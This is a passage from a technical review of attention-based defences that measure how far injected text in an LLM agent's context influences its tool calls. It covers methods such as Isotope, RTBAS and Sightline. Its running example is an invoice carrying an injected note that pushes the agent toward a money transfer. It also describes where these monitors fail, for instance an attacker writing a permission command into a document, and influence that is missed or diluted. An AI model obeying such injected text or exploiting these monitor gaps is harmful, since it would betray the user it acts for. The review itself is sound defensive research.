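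Flow agreed better with the blanking test in the middle layers of Abnar and Zuidema's model, but it requires a lot of computation. They estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. It also notes that Abnar and Zuidema had checked both methods only against scores computed from the same network, never against an independent record of which inputs mattered.

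The results also depend on the model. On DistilBERT, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, the correlation with gradient-based importance in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All of these tests used encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. An agent's model is a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. More positions can therefore attend to early tokens, which receive more attention as a result, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout and flow towards them. In an agent's input, the earliest tokens belong to the system message.

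Researchers still modify rollout for new kinds of model. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), for instance, applies it to models that process video and text, replacing the plain average over heads with one that gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image.

### Weighting attention by what each token sends

Rollout counts a token with a large attention weight as a large contributor even if its value vector is short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector that a token adds. They multiply the value vector by the head's output matrix, which maps it into the residual stream's space, then multiply by the attention weight and take the length of the result.

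They applied this to BERT, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads give a lot of attention to punctuation and to the special token that separates two paragraphs, but the vectors from these tokens were short, so they contributed little. For the separator, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, meaning that its vectors tended to be shorter when it received more attention. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, although it gave both about the same attention. AttnTrace relies partly on heavily attended punctuation and does not correct for vector length, though findings from BERT may not carry over to the larger decoders AttnTrace was built for.

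Length ignores direction. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead measure how close each contribution is to the total. If the vector y at some position is the sum of several contributions z, then

closeness of z = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of z is its closeness divided by the sum of all the closeness values. Take the three contributions (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 2). The closeness values are 4, 2 and 0, so the importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If length alone decided, the third contribution would get 0.14, although it works against the sum.

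The method starts at the vector that produces the prediction and works backwards. It lists each head's contribution to this vector from each position, along with the contributions of the MLP block and the residual stream. It keeps the contributions above a threshold, usually between 0.01 and 0.04, and repeats these steps for each one. The result is a graph of routes through the model, without a final percentage for each source.

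Ferrando and Voita tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads responsible by activation patching, which swaps internal values between two contrasting prompts and checks whether the answer changes. The routes consisted largely of the same heads, and the method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated form of patching. The routes also included some heads that were active for every prompt. Comparing the routes with those for a contrasting prompt removed these heads. A defence that measures influence on a tool call has a similar problem, because much of what reaches the decision token would be the same whichever tool the model chose.

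The method takes the attention weights as given, so a token gets no credit for changing how much attention a head gives to other tokens. Some newer methods do include this effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tests its own token scores against information flow routes and against AttnLRP, which also traces influence through the softmax. Some methods of this kind give signed scores, which distinguish tokens that made a prediction more likely from those that made it less likely.

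Researchers have not settled on one measure. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces information to target reinforcement learning, and it treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that one token takes from another. That is accurate only if the value vectors have similar lengths. *CONDUIT* (2026), a method for reusing stored computations in models that process images, weights attention by the length of the value vectors. It measures these vectors before the output matrix is applied, because the model already keeps them in memory.

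### Isotope's propagation rule

Isotope uses a weighted form of rollout to track the sources of a tool call. Each position t has a profile at each layer l, written U[l][t], which lists the share of each source: the system message, the user and every retrieved document. An input token starts with a share of 1 for its own source and 0 for the others. Each layer then updates the profile:

U[l+1][t] = (1 − α) × U[l][t] + α × Σ_j W[t,j] × U[l][j]

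The first term is what the position keeps from the layer before. The second is what attention brings in, summed over every position up to t. W[t,j] is the adjusted attention weight from position t to position j. α is the fraction of the new content that comes from attention, and it has a separate value for each position and layer. Setting α to 0.5 and using the plain average of the heads gives ordinary rollout.

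The table shows one update, with invented numbers, for a bracket that the program wrote after the invoice. The bracket's attention weights are 0.2 on the first token of the system message, 0.5 on a word in the user's request and 0.3 on a word in the injected note, and α is 0.2.

| | System | User | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket before the layer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Brought in by attention | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
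| Bracket after the layer (0.8 × first row + 0.2 × second row) | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

If the decision token later attends to this bracket, the invoice receives 6% of the credit for whatever it collects there.

Each row of the table always adds up to 1. The weights in W add up to 1 for each position, and so do 1 − α and α, so a new profile is a weighted average of older profiles that each add up to 1. One source's share can grow only if another's shrinks, so a document's share does not grow just because the model has many layers.

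Isotope changes rollout's inputs in four ways. First, it measures α instead of assuming it. Isotope's documentation reports a median of 0.19 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, well below rollout's assumed 0.5, so rollout replaces a position's content much too quickly. The measurement compares only vector lengths, and the rule has no term for the MLP blocks.

The second change multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggested. Like CONDUIT, Isotope measures this length before applying the output matrix. This is an approximation, because the output matrix can lengthen some vectors and shorten others.

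The third change is that Isotope uses entropy to weight the average over heads, so that heads with concentrated attention count for more than heads that spread it widely. A head that gives 0.97 of its attention to one token and 0.01 to each of three others has an entropy of 0.17, while a head that gives 0.25 to each of the four has an entropy of 1.39. Without this weighting, the diffuse heads would carry a little of every source to every position. But a head that gives nearly all its attention to the attention sink also has low entropy, so the weighting can raise the sink's share unless the value vectors correct for it.

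The fourth is an edge threshold. It deletes links below a set weight (0.01 in the sample record in Isotope's documentation) and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This removes noise, but it can also remove influence spread across many tokens. If a hundred tokens of an injected note each had a weight of 0.005, they would account for half the attention, and the threshold would delete all of them. MindGuard's squared weights have the same weakness.

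Isotope also has to track influence through the text that the model writes. If the program labelled generated tokens as trusted, an injected instruction could influence one of them, and that token's effect on the rest of the call would count as trusted. Isotope therefore gives each generated token the final profile of the position that produced it. If the decision token's profile is 93% system, 3% user and 4% invoice, the word "transfer" starts the next step with those shares, and the recipient's address inherits part of them. The brackets and field labels still start as trusted text because the program writes them regardless of what the model has read.

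### How rollout loses the document

When Isotope's developer ran ordinary rollout on the same tests, it measured zero influence for injections that had clearly succeeded. The documentation attributes this to the attention sink. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its profile remains 100% system in every layer. Any position that attends to this sink token becomes slightly more "system" and slightly less of everything else.

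For example, suppose that every token in a document gives 0.4 of its attention to the sink and 0.6 to other tokens in the same document. Under rollout, half of each new vector comes from attention, so a token keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its document share in each layer. After 24 layers it keeps 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005.

With a measured α of 0.19, attention replaces less of the vector. If the sink's value vectors are also only 0.28 times the normal length, its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112. Dividing by the new total of 0.712 gives 0.157. The loss per layer is 0.19 × 0.157, or about 0.03.

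| Version | α | Weight of the sink | Kept per layer | Kept after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.005 |
| Measured α only | 0.19 | 0.400 | 0.924 | 0.15 |
| Value vectors only | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.921 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.970 | 0.48 |

The two corrections help about equally, and neither is enough alone. The case is artificial, but it resembles what happened in the model. Isotope's documentation reports that under rollout, the untrusted share at one decision token fell from 0.125 to 0.001 over 24 layers, which is equivalent to keeping about 82% of it at each layer. This loss may explain MindGuard's finding that rollout masked the signs of an attack.

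### The contested share

Even after these corrections, most of the content at the decision token comes from the system message and the fixed parts of the input. In the sample record from Isotope, the agent tried to call the transfer tool, and the final profile was 0.93 system, 0.029 user and 0.041 invoice. A raw untrusted share of about 4% looks harmless. The system's share is much the same for every tool the model might choose, however, so Isotope leaves it out and compares only the two sources that compete for control:

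contested share = untrusted / (untrusted + user) = 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.029) = 0.586

The invoice contributed more to the choice than the user did, and Isotope withheld the call. A contested share above 0.5 always means that untrusted text outweighed the user. The contested share also stays the same if loss to the sink reduces both shares by the same factor. But it depends on the user's share as much as on the document's. If the user's share in this record had been half as large, the contested share would have risen to 0.74 with no change in the invoice's contribution. When both shares are close to zero, small errors in either can change the ratio greatly.

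Isotope calculates separate scores for the choice of tool and for each argument. Its developer chose thresholds by looking at the scores on seven of the test tasks.

| What the score refers to | Contested share |
|---|---|
| Harmless choice of tool, no untrusted text in the input | 0.000 |
| Harmless choice of tool, untrusted text in the input | 0.073–0.074 |
| Attacker's choice of tool | 0.544–0.619 |
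| Recipient that the user supplied | 0.005–0.185 |
| Recipient that the attacker supplied | 0.71–0.734 |
| Content of harmless actions, such as the body of an email | 0.55–0.60 |

The body of a harmless email scores as high as an attacker's choice of tool, so Isotope, like MindGuard, needs separate scores. The gap between the harmless and malicious choices is wide, but the ranges are narrow, probably because there were so few decisions.

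### Why yes-or-no marks saturate

Isotope can also run its rule with boolean taint, a yes-or-no mark that a position receives if it attends to any marked position, however weakly. Without an edge threshold, one layer marks everything after the document, and a threshold delays this only briefly. If each position keeps links to ten others, up to ten positions can pass a mark to it after one layer, a hundred after two and a thousand after three, more than a typical prompt in Isotope's tests contains. In those tests, the mark reached the decision token within a few layers in both attacked and harmless runs.

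*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same spread across an agent's successive steps. A graded rule follows the same links but passes only a small share of the influence through a weak link.

The next table compares Isotope's versions on the same runs. The harmless decisions all come from tasks without an injection. The two boolean versions, one of which used Isotope's own attention weights, gave identical results.

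| Version | Mean score, attacks | Mean score, harmless | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope's rule, contested share | 0.646 | 0.069 | 9.4 | 1.00 |
| Isotope's rule, raw untrusted share | 0.045 | 0.004 | 11.9 | 1.00 |
| Isotope's rule, no edge threshold | 0.514 | 0.112 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| Boolean taint (both versions) | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

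Boolean taint marked every attack and two-thirds of the harmless decisions, so each attack scored higher than one-third of the harmless decisions and tied with the rest. Counting each tie as half gives the AUROC of 0.67. The unmarked third probably had no untrusted text in the input, so the score only detected whether such text was present.

All three graded versions of Isotope's rule separated the two groups perfectly. The edge threshold widened the gap without changing the ranking. The raw untrusted share worked as well as the contested share and had a larger ratio between its means. On these tasks, then, the main benefit of the contested share was a threshold that people can interpret.

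Rollout ranked most attacks above most harmless decisions, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though Isotope's documentation says it carries too little signal to be usable. Its scores were so small that they round to zero, so a threshold suited to the contested share would miss all the attacks, but a much lower one would catch most of them. The tiny values also suggest that the rollout row shows a raw share. If so, the fairest comparison is with the second row of the table.

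These results are weak evidence for any of the versions. The undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in only about seven of the 16 attack tasks, and one developer wrote all the tasks and ran them on one small model. The table also omits the harder comparison, between attacks and harmless actions taken while an injection is in the input. According to the documentation, the injection influences these harmless actions too, and Isotope sometimes withholds them. MindGuard's false alarms rose in the same situation.

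The documentation has several inconsistencies. It gives the number of tasks as 26 in most places and 24 in another. It says that rollout mixes in attention "2.3×" too strongly, but 0.5 divided by 0.19 is 2.6. It reports the loss under rollout over 24 layers but describes the model as having 28, so that measurement may come from a different model. It also calls its threshold of 0.35 the middle of the range from 0.10 to 0.50, but the middle is 0.30. None of these errors reverses a result, but they are a reason to repeat the measurements before relying on them.

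### Whether the extra layers improve the estimate

The case for tracing through every layer is strong in theory, but Isotope's comparison does not include a direct measure like MindGuard's, so it can't show whether the extra work improved the scores.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. The system examines calls that ordinary programs make to a language model. A program fills the gaps in a prompt template with values such as a query or a document, and Sightline estimates which of these values the model used to produce its output.

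Xu and colleagues first prove a limit on how much small changes to a passage can alter the vector at a later position. The limit starts at 1 for positions in the passage and 0 elsewhere, and grows from layer to layer:

new limit at t = Λ × old limit at t + ρ × Σ (attention weight × gain × old limit at j)

The sum covers every earlier position j and every head. The gain is the most that a head could amplify a change at j, and Λ and ρ are similar maximum factors for the rest of the layer. If no chain of attention links connects the passage to a position, the limit there is zero, so to a first approximation, small changes to the passage have no effect on that position.

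This has the same form as Isotope's rule, except that the multipliers do not add up to 1. A link with a weight of 0.02 and a gain of 30 contributes 0.6 to the sum, but Isotope's rule would treat it as minor. Isotope's score is a share that ignores gains, so it is an estimate that depends on the propagation model. It cannot be an upper bound in this sense, although Isotope's documentation describes it as an upper bound on untrusted influence. A true bound multiplies maximum factors over dozens of layers, so it can far exceed any real effect. Xu and colleagues use their result to decide what to measure, and they set Sightline's thresholds from labelled examples.

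Influence takes the direct route when an output position attends to the passage itself at some layer. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing the passage. Adding routes with one intermediate position did not make Sightline more accurate, and neither did weighting attention by the length of the value vectors.

Xu and colleagues' result favours the simpler measures, but in half of their cases the direct route accounted for less than 71% of the effect. The result may also not apply to injected instructions, because the calls came from ordinary software, where nobody was trying to hide the route. Sightline records the attention of every head separately and learns from examples which heads matter. It can learn to discount a head that attends to a passage without passing on anything useful, while Isotope must correct for this with a fixed formula. Rollout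 averages the heads, which discards the information needed to learn which ones matter.

Intermediate routes must matter more in models that restrict how far attention reaches. In a sliding-window layer, a position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If every layer had a window of 1,000 tokens, a note 3,000 tokens before the decision could influence it only through intermediate positions, and a measure of direct attention would always give the note a score of zero.

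### What the trace needs from the model

Following attention through the layers requires the attention weights from every layer. The fastest attention software never stores these weights, so Isotope and similar tools have to use a slower method, called eager attention, that does. For a 900-token prompt on a 28-layer model, the weights take up about 1 GB. Isotope processes the prompt in pieces of 128 tokens, which keeps the total below 200 MB without changing the result.

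On an Apple M2 computer, Isotope's own calculations added 8.4% to the model's running time, and eager attention was no slower than the standard method. According to the documentation, eager attention would slow the model much more on Nvidia hardware, where the fast software saves the most time.

In some recent hybrid models, most layers move information between positions by means other than attention, so they have no attention weights to read. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, could read full attention in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only at every fourth layer, with three unread layers in between. If information from the injected note moves to a bracket in one of those unread layers, a trace based on attention misses the move. If the decision token later attends to the bracket, its profile will still list the bracket as trusted.

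Xu and colleagues analysed this gap for Mamba2, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. One kind of influence resembles attention, because each token adds content to the summary and later positions read that content with a weight that can be calculated. A trace could include these weights if the software recorded them.

The other kind has no counterpart in attention. When the model reads a token, that token also determines how much of the existing summary fades, so an injected note could weaken the user's earlier request without adding any content. If a token's fading strength is 0.5, everything before it would count 65% more without that fading (e^0.5 − 1 = 0.65). The size of this effect does not depend on how much later positions read from the token, so even a complete record of those readings would not capture it.

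Reading only the attention layers can still be useful. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on three ordinary transformers and one hybrid with Mamba2 layers. It was more accurate than the competing methods on all four, although the difference on the hybrid was not statistically significant.

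## Weighting attention by gradients and reading it from a substitute model

The methods described so far read attention from the agent's own model, so they cannot work with a closed model whose provider keeps its internal values private. RTBAS, a defence by Zhong and colleagues, protects agents that run on GPT-4o, which is closed. It passes the agent's input and output through a small open model and reads that model's attention. It also multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which estimates how much the output depended on that weight.

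### Attention multiplied by its gradient

A model's loss on an output token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. RTBAS estimates how much this loss would change without a particular input token. Measuring the change directly, with a removal test, requires a new run for every input token.

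The estimate starts with one link, from the output position to one input token in one head. Call its attention weight a, and let L(a) be the loss as a function of this weight, with everything else fixed. The gradient g is the slope of L at the current value of a. For a small change in the weight, the loss changes by about the slope times the change. Hiding the token takes the weight from a to 0, a change of −a, so

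L(0) ≈ L(a) − a × g

and therefore

L(a) − L(0) ≈ a × g

Zhong and colleagues drop the sign of this product and add up the results:

importance of an input token = sum over all heads and layers of |a × g|

Suppose a head gives the word "transfer" in the injected note a weight of 0.09, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −10. The product is −0.9, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.9 and reduce the probability of the output token to about 41% of its original value. If the same head gives the attention sink a weight of 0.64 with a slope of −0.1, the product is −0.064. Multiplying by the gradient therefore reduces the sink's score without a separate filter. The gradient also reflects how later layers use the information, which attention weights and value vectors do not.

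The approximation comes from research on which attention heads a model can do without. Zhong and colleagues cite *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) for it. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses a version that scores whole heads, and notes that one forward and one backward pass are enough to score them all. The backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how each internal value affects the loss.

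A straight-line estimate can be badly wrong when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the model's score for "transfer" exceeds its score for the only alternative by 20 times the weight on the note, and that weight is 0.5. The probability of "transfer" is then 0.99995, and the formula predicts that cutting the link would raise the loss by about 0.0005. The loss would actually rise by 0.69, because the probability would fall to 0.5. The same certainty shrinks the estimates for all other input tokens, so comparing a passage with the rest of the input, as RTBAS does, corrects much of this error.

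The formula makes two other simplifications. It holds the attention weights on the other tokens fixed, although hiding a token would increase them. It also counts only links that end at the output position, so, like MindGuard, it misses influence that arrives through other tokens.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the influence. If one head's link to a token contributes −0.5 and another's +0.4, the signed total is −0.1, but the absolute values add to 0.9. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses absolute values so that opposite signs do not cancel. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) also keeps a signed version, which separates heads that support an output from heads that work against it.

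In the invoice example, the agent might ignore the injected note and email Alice. The note could still get a high score, even though it would have made that email less likely. This makes sense for a security label, since a passage that makes a call less likely still influences it. But you can't tell from the score whether the agent obeyed an instruction or resisted it.

### From token scores to relevant passages

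Zhong and colleagues first checked whether the scores reflect known dependencies. They took recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and Claude agents, rewrote the tool calls as ordinary sentences, and scored them with OPT-125m, an open model from 2022 with 125 million parameters. Each passage's score was its highest token score divided by the highest token score in the whole input. They used text matching and the meaning of the calls to label 3,424 pairs of a passage and a tool call as dependent or not. For example, booking a flight depends on the result of looking it up.

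Between 74% and 86% of the independent pairs scored below 0.2, depending on the agent. Among the dependent pairs, 14% scored below 0.2 for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude, so a cut-off at 0.2 would miss almost half of the dependencies in Claude's runs.

RTBAS replaces the cut-off with a small neural network that takes six statistics about each passage as input. The first two are the passage's share of the total score and its mean token score divided by the mean for all input tokens. If a passage contains 50 of 1,000 input tokens and has 20% of the total score, its relative mean is 0.20 × 1,000 / 50 = 4. The other four are the 20th, 50th, 80th and 99th percentiles of the passage's token scores, which help distinguish a passage with a few very important words from one whose words all matter slightly. MindGuard and AttnTrace handle this difference with fixed rules, but RTBAS learns from examples how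 to combine the statistics.

The network is a two-layer LSTM. It reads the passages in order, carrying a memory from each one to the next, and labels each as relevant or irrelevant to the output. Its training and test data came from 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, and its accuracy was 85% on the training data and 81% on the test data.

An accuracy of 81% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the passages were relevant. If 80% were irrelevant, labeling every passage irrelevant would be 80% accurate. The training cases also came from the benchmark later used to evaluate the whole system, so the network may do worse on unfamiliar applications.

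### What a second model's attention can show

For the main evaluation, Zhong and colleagues read attention from Phi-3-Mini, another small open model, while GPT-4o made the decisions. The score therefore measures how much Phi-3-Mini relied on a passage to predict what GPT-4o had written, and does not measure the computation inside GPT-4o.

The two models can still agree when the dependency is visible in the text. If the agent sends money to an address that appears only in the injected note, almost any language model will use the note to predict that address. The substitute is less reliable when two passages could explain the same output. It could also miss an attack that uses nonsensical text tuned to GPT-4o, because that text might not affect Phi-3-Mini.

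*AttriBoT* (2024) also uses a small model as a substitute for a larger one. It measures how the probability of a finished response changes when part of the context is removed. The effects in the small model correlated highly with those in a larger model of the same family. The small model only had to assign a probability to the response, not write it.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses attention to help decide what to keep when shortening an agent's history, and it tests a substitute model from a different family than the agent. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent, accuracy on one benchmark was 67.6% with the agent's own attention, 68.2% with attention from Qwen3-0.6B, and 63.4% without attention. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. A substitute can evidently find text that an agent will need, but explaining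 one particular decision is harder.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested explanations directly by giving eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts and removing one sentence at a time to see how each model's answer shifted. The table shows r², the fraction of the variation in one measurement that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

| Comparison | Median r² |
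|---|---|
| Average attention in one open model and in another | 0.90 |
| Effects of removing sentences in an open model and in a closed one | 0.40 |
| Attention in an open model and effects of removal in a closed one | 0.001–0.004 |

The models attended to the same sentences, but this attention was almost no help in identifying which sentences affected a closed model's answer. This may be partly because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can shift an answer either way. None of the three ways of combining attention in the last row, including rollout, used gradients. RTBAS uses gradients to turn attention into an estimate of the effect of removal, so its score might transfer better than these results suggest. The second row suggests how well the score could do if that estimate were accurate.

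Chlenski and colleagues also found that a substitute model works best when one passage dominates. They measured the effect of removing each sentence on Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, and used this to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. For the third of questions where Qwen's answer had the strongest support from a single sentence, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word overlap and 29% for chance. For the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Copying a payment address from an injected note resembles the first group, but choosing a tool based on several passages is probably closer to the second.

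### Removing text and writing the call again

RTBAS uses the score only to decide what the agent may read, so it does not rely on the score being correct. Each passage has a security label that records its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or private). Developers can define more levels, and they also write a policy that sets the most restrictive label allowed for each tool.

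The agent writes a preliminary message using its whole history. The screener marks the passages that seem relevant to that message, and RTBAS computes the least restrictive label that covers them all. For example, a trusted private passage and an untrusted public one together produce a label of untrusted and private. RTBAS then removes every passage that this label does not cover, and the agent writes its message again from what is left. If the new message contains a tool call that the policy does not allow under the label, the user must confirm it. The tool's output inherits the restrictions of the call as well as its own.

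In the invoice example, the screener might mark only the user's request as relevant. The label would be trusted, so RTBAS would remove the invoice, including the injected note. The agent could not obey the note, but it would not know the total either. If the screener marked the invoice as relevant, the agent would see both the total and the note, under an untrusted label. A policy that requires trusted input for emails and payments would then stop both the transfer and the harmless email and ask the user about each.

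A screening error therefore does limited harm. The agent may lose information it needs if the screener misses a relevant passage, and the user gets unnecessary questions if it marks too many. In either case, untrusted text cannot influence a call that RTBAS treats as trusted, except in the narrow sense that an attacker's wording may affect whether the screener keeps the attacker's text.

Security depends instead on the labels, the policy and the user's answers. A passage wrongly labelled as trusted stays in view whatever its score. Tools can also remove a restriction by accident. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent is allowed to send private data in a message to its own user, and a second tool returns sent messages labelled as public. Private data that passes through both tools therefore ends up labelled as public.

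The published pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. For the agent's final reply to the user, it prepares the shortened history but then passes the full one to the model, although the paper defines this step as using the shortened version. If a developer copied the pseudocode exactly, removed text could influence a reply that carries a trusted label into the next turn.

### Results on AgentDojo

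Zhong and colleagues ran RTBAS on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, with GPT-4o as the agent. The paper reports 79 user tasks, but its table adds up to the usual 97. No user was available to confirm anything, so RTBAS skipped every call the policy did not allow.

RTBAS stopped all attacks that violated the policy. RTBAS compared its attention screener with a language-model judge that reads the history and lists passages as relevant. Without attacks, utility fell by 7.4% with the attention screener and by 10% with the judge. Under attack, it fell by 3% with the attention screener and by less than 1% with the judge, so the abstract's figure of 2% does not cover the attention screener.

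The perfect result against attacks is not evidence that the attention score works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4o agent with labels and policy checks but no screening, and inspecting the runs by hand showed that no attack had succeeded. The benefit of a screener can therefore be measured only by how many harmless tasks the agent still completes.

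RTBAS's utility without attacks differed widely between AgentDojo's environments. In the travel and office tasks, it was on average 5% higher than with no defence. In the Slack tasks, it dropped to 33% with the attention screener and 22% with the judge. Many of the Slack tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on it, or to post a summary of the site in a trusted channel. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and think the user should be asked about them.

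The labels and policy probably explain most of the Slack drop. In Costa and colleagues' tests, policy checks alone reduced Slack utility from 93% to 20%. Their system, FIDES, stores untrusted text outside the model's view and can use a separate model without tools to extract what the task needs. It completed 48% of the Slack tasks with the same checks. The comparison is rough because the two studies labelled the data differently. Within RTBAS, however, both screeners beat a rule that treats every passage as relevant.

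### Private data and the comparison with a judge

RTBAS also aims to prevent accidental leaks, such as an agent including a user's passport number where it isn't needed. The paper introduces 37 tasks for three simulated applications (payments, flight booking and shopping), in which the agent may come across private data. A good defence asks for confirmation whenever a call would disclose such data, and not otherwise.

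The paper appears to swap its definitions of the two error rates. It defines a false positive as a leak that the defence fails to detect, and a false negative as a harmless call that it flags. But in the table, a defence that always asks has a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 30%. That defence cannot miss a leak, so its errors must be needless questions, which means the table uses the terms in their usual sense. The rates are also fractions of all 37 tasks. The usual formula divides by harmless cases only, and would give this defence a false-positive rate of 100%.

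The table below converts the rates back to numbers of tasks. Its last column shows how often a defence identified exactly which categories of private data a call involved.

| Defence | Needless question | Missing question | Exact categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 | 0 | 57% |
| Remove all private data | 0 | 19 | 22% |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 | 57% |
| RTBAS with a judge | 3 | 4 | 70% |

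A missing question means that the defence removed private data and continued without asking, not that data leaked. For example, it might try to book a flight without the user's card number.

Both versions of RTBAS made fewer errors overall than either simple rule, but the judge was clearly better than the attention screener. Always asking produced 11 needless questions. If those cover every task that required no question, the attention screener still asked in about half of them. It also identified the exact categories no more often than a rule that assumes every call discloses everything. The paper's table labels both RTBAS columns "LLM Judge", but the text attributes the 70% to the judge.

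The weaker screening had little effect on the number of tasks completed. When the user refused every request for confirmation, the agent finished 43% of the tasks with attention and 40% with the judge, compared with 35% when RTBAS removed all private data. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention catches the dependencies essential to a task but misses subtler ones. They think the judge benefits from writing out its reasoning.

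In *AgentArmor*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) considered using attention features like these for their defence but chose a judge instead. They needed to handle conditional requests, such as rescheduling a pickup only if a flight is more than two hours late, and delegated ones, such as deploying software according to the instructions in its README file. They rate attention as highly accurate but unable to handle such requests. They also rate it, unlike the judge, as able to withstand attacks designed to evade it. They give no measurements for these ratings, and elsewhere in the paper they say that attention-based detectors are vulnerable to such attacks.

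On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the average run took 4.4 seconds without a defence, 8.7 seconds with the attention screener and 9.7 seconds with the judge. The cost per task rose from 1.5 cents without a defence to 2.8 cents with the screener and 3.2 cents with the judge. Much of the screener's extra cost comes from GPT-4o, which writes each message twice. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could write the first draft, since the draft never appears in the final output.

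## Using the measured share to allow or withhold an action

RTBAS uses attention only to choose what the agent may read, and it uses labels and a policy to decide whether to allow each tool call. Isotope bases that decision on the attention measurement. A component called the gate withholds a call when the call's contested share, which compares the influence of untrusted text with that of the user, is above a threshold.

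### One action through the gate

In the invoice example, the agent has run its search and the injected note is now in its context. The program writes the opening of the next tool call, and at the decision token the model gives its highest score to `transfer`. Isotope computes the contested share at this position. The model then writes the recipient and the amount, and Isotope computes a share for each. The program runs the tool only if none of these shares is above its threshold.

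In Isotope's sample record of such a call, the choice of tool had a share of 0.586, above the threshold of 0.35. The recipient had a share of 0.731, above its threshold of 0.45. Either one alone would have stopped the transfer. An ordinary email to Alice passes the same checks, even if its body draws heavily on the invoice, because Isotope sets no threshold for content.

The threshold for choosing a tool depends on the tool. For search it is 1, which no share can exceed, so the agent can always search. That suits Isotope's simulated search over local documents. A real web search is riskier because outsiders may be able to observe its effects, as Costa and colleagues point out, and an attacker could get the agent to put private data in the query.

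When the gate withholds a call, the program notifies the agent in a system message and removes that tool from its options for the rest of the run. The agent can still finish the task with other tools.

Isotope also writes a record, called an influence certificate, for every action the agent attempts, including those Isotope withholds. The certificate lists the tool, the verdict, the threshold, each source's share and the calculation settings. Auditors need the settings because the same call would get a different score under another propagation model, such as ordinary rollout. The certificate also contains a digest, a short code computed from the whole record. If someone edits the record, the digest no longer matches. But anyone who can rewrite the log can also compute a new digest, so the documentation recommends storage that only allows additions.

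### Why a document cannot authorise itself

A user who wants a document to influence an action can write a command such as "@declassify(doc:oncall, send_email)" in the request. This declassification reduces the weight of the document named "oncall" when the agent tries to send an email, but not when it tries to transfer money. The user can also limit how many times and for how many turns the declassification applies.

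If a permission removed three-quarters of the invoice's weight in the sample record, the contested share for the choice of tool would fall from 0.586 to 0.26, below the threshold. The certificate would still show 0.586 and list the deduction separately, so an auditor could see how strongly the invoice influenced the choice and why the gate allowed it.

An attacker can write the same command into a document, as in one of Isotope's test tasks. The command has no effect there because Isotope accepts permissions only from trusted parts of the input. This protection fails if a developer lets outsiders write into those parts. For example, if a company passed a stranger's message to Isotope as the user's request, the stranger could grant any permission.

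Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies a similar principle to private data. In its example policy for posting to a chat channel, an agent that has read only trusted text may post freely. If the agent has read untrusted text, the system asks the user before posting unless everyone in the channel already has access to the content, so an injected instruction can't authorise a disclosure. Information-flow researchers usually reserve "declassification" for releasing private data in this way, and call the permission that Isotope grants "endorsement".

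### Results on 26 tasks

Isotope's developer tested the gate on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 injection tasks and 10 harmless ones. Each injection task also included a legitimate request from the user. In every condition, including the one without a defence, the developer used the system message to tell the model that text returned by tools is data, not instructions.

The table compares five rules, with the published rates converted to numbers of tasks. The argument check allows a consequential action only if every argument that carries authority appears word for word in trusted text. The strict rule blocks every consequential action once untrusted text is in the context.

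| Rule | Successful attacks (of 16) | Harmless tasks completed (of 10) | User's request completed in injection tasks (of 16) |
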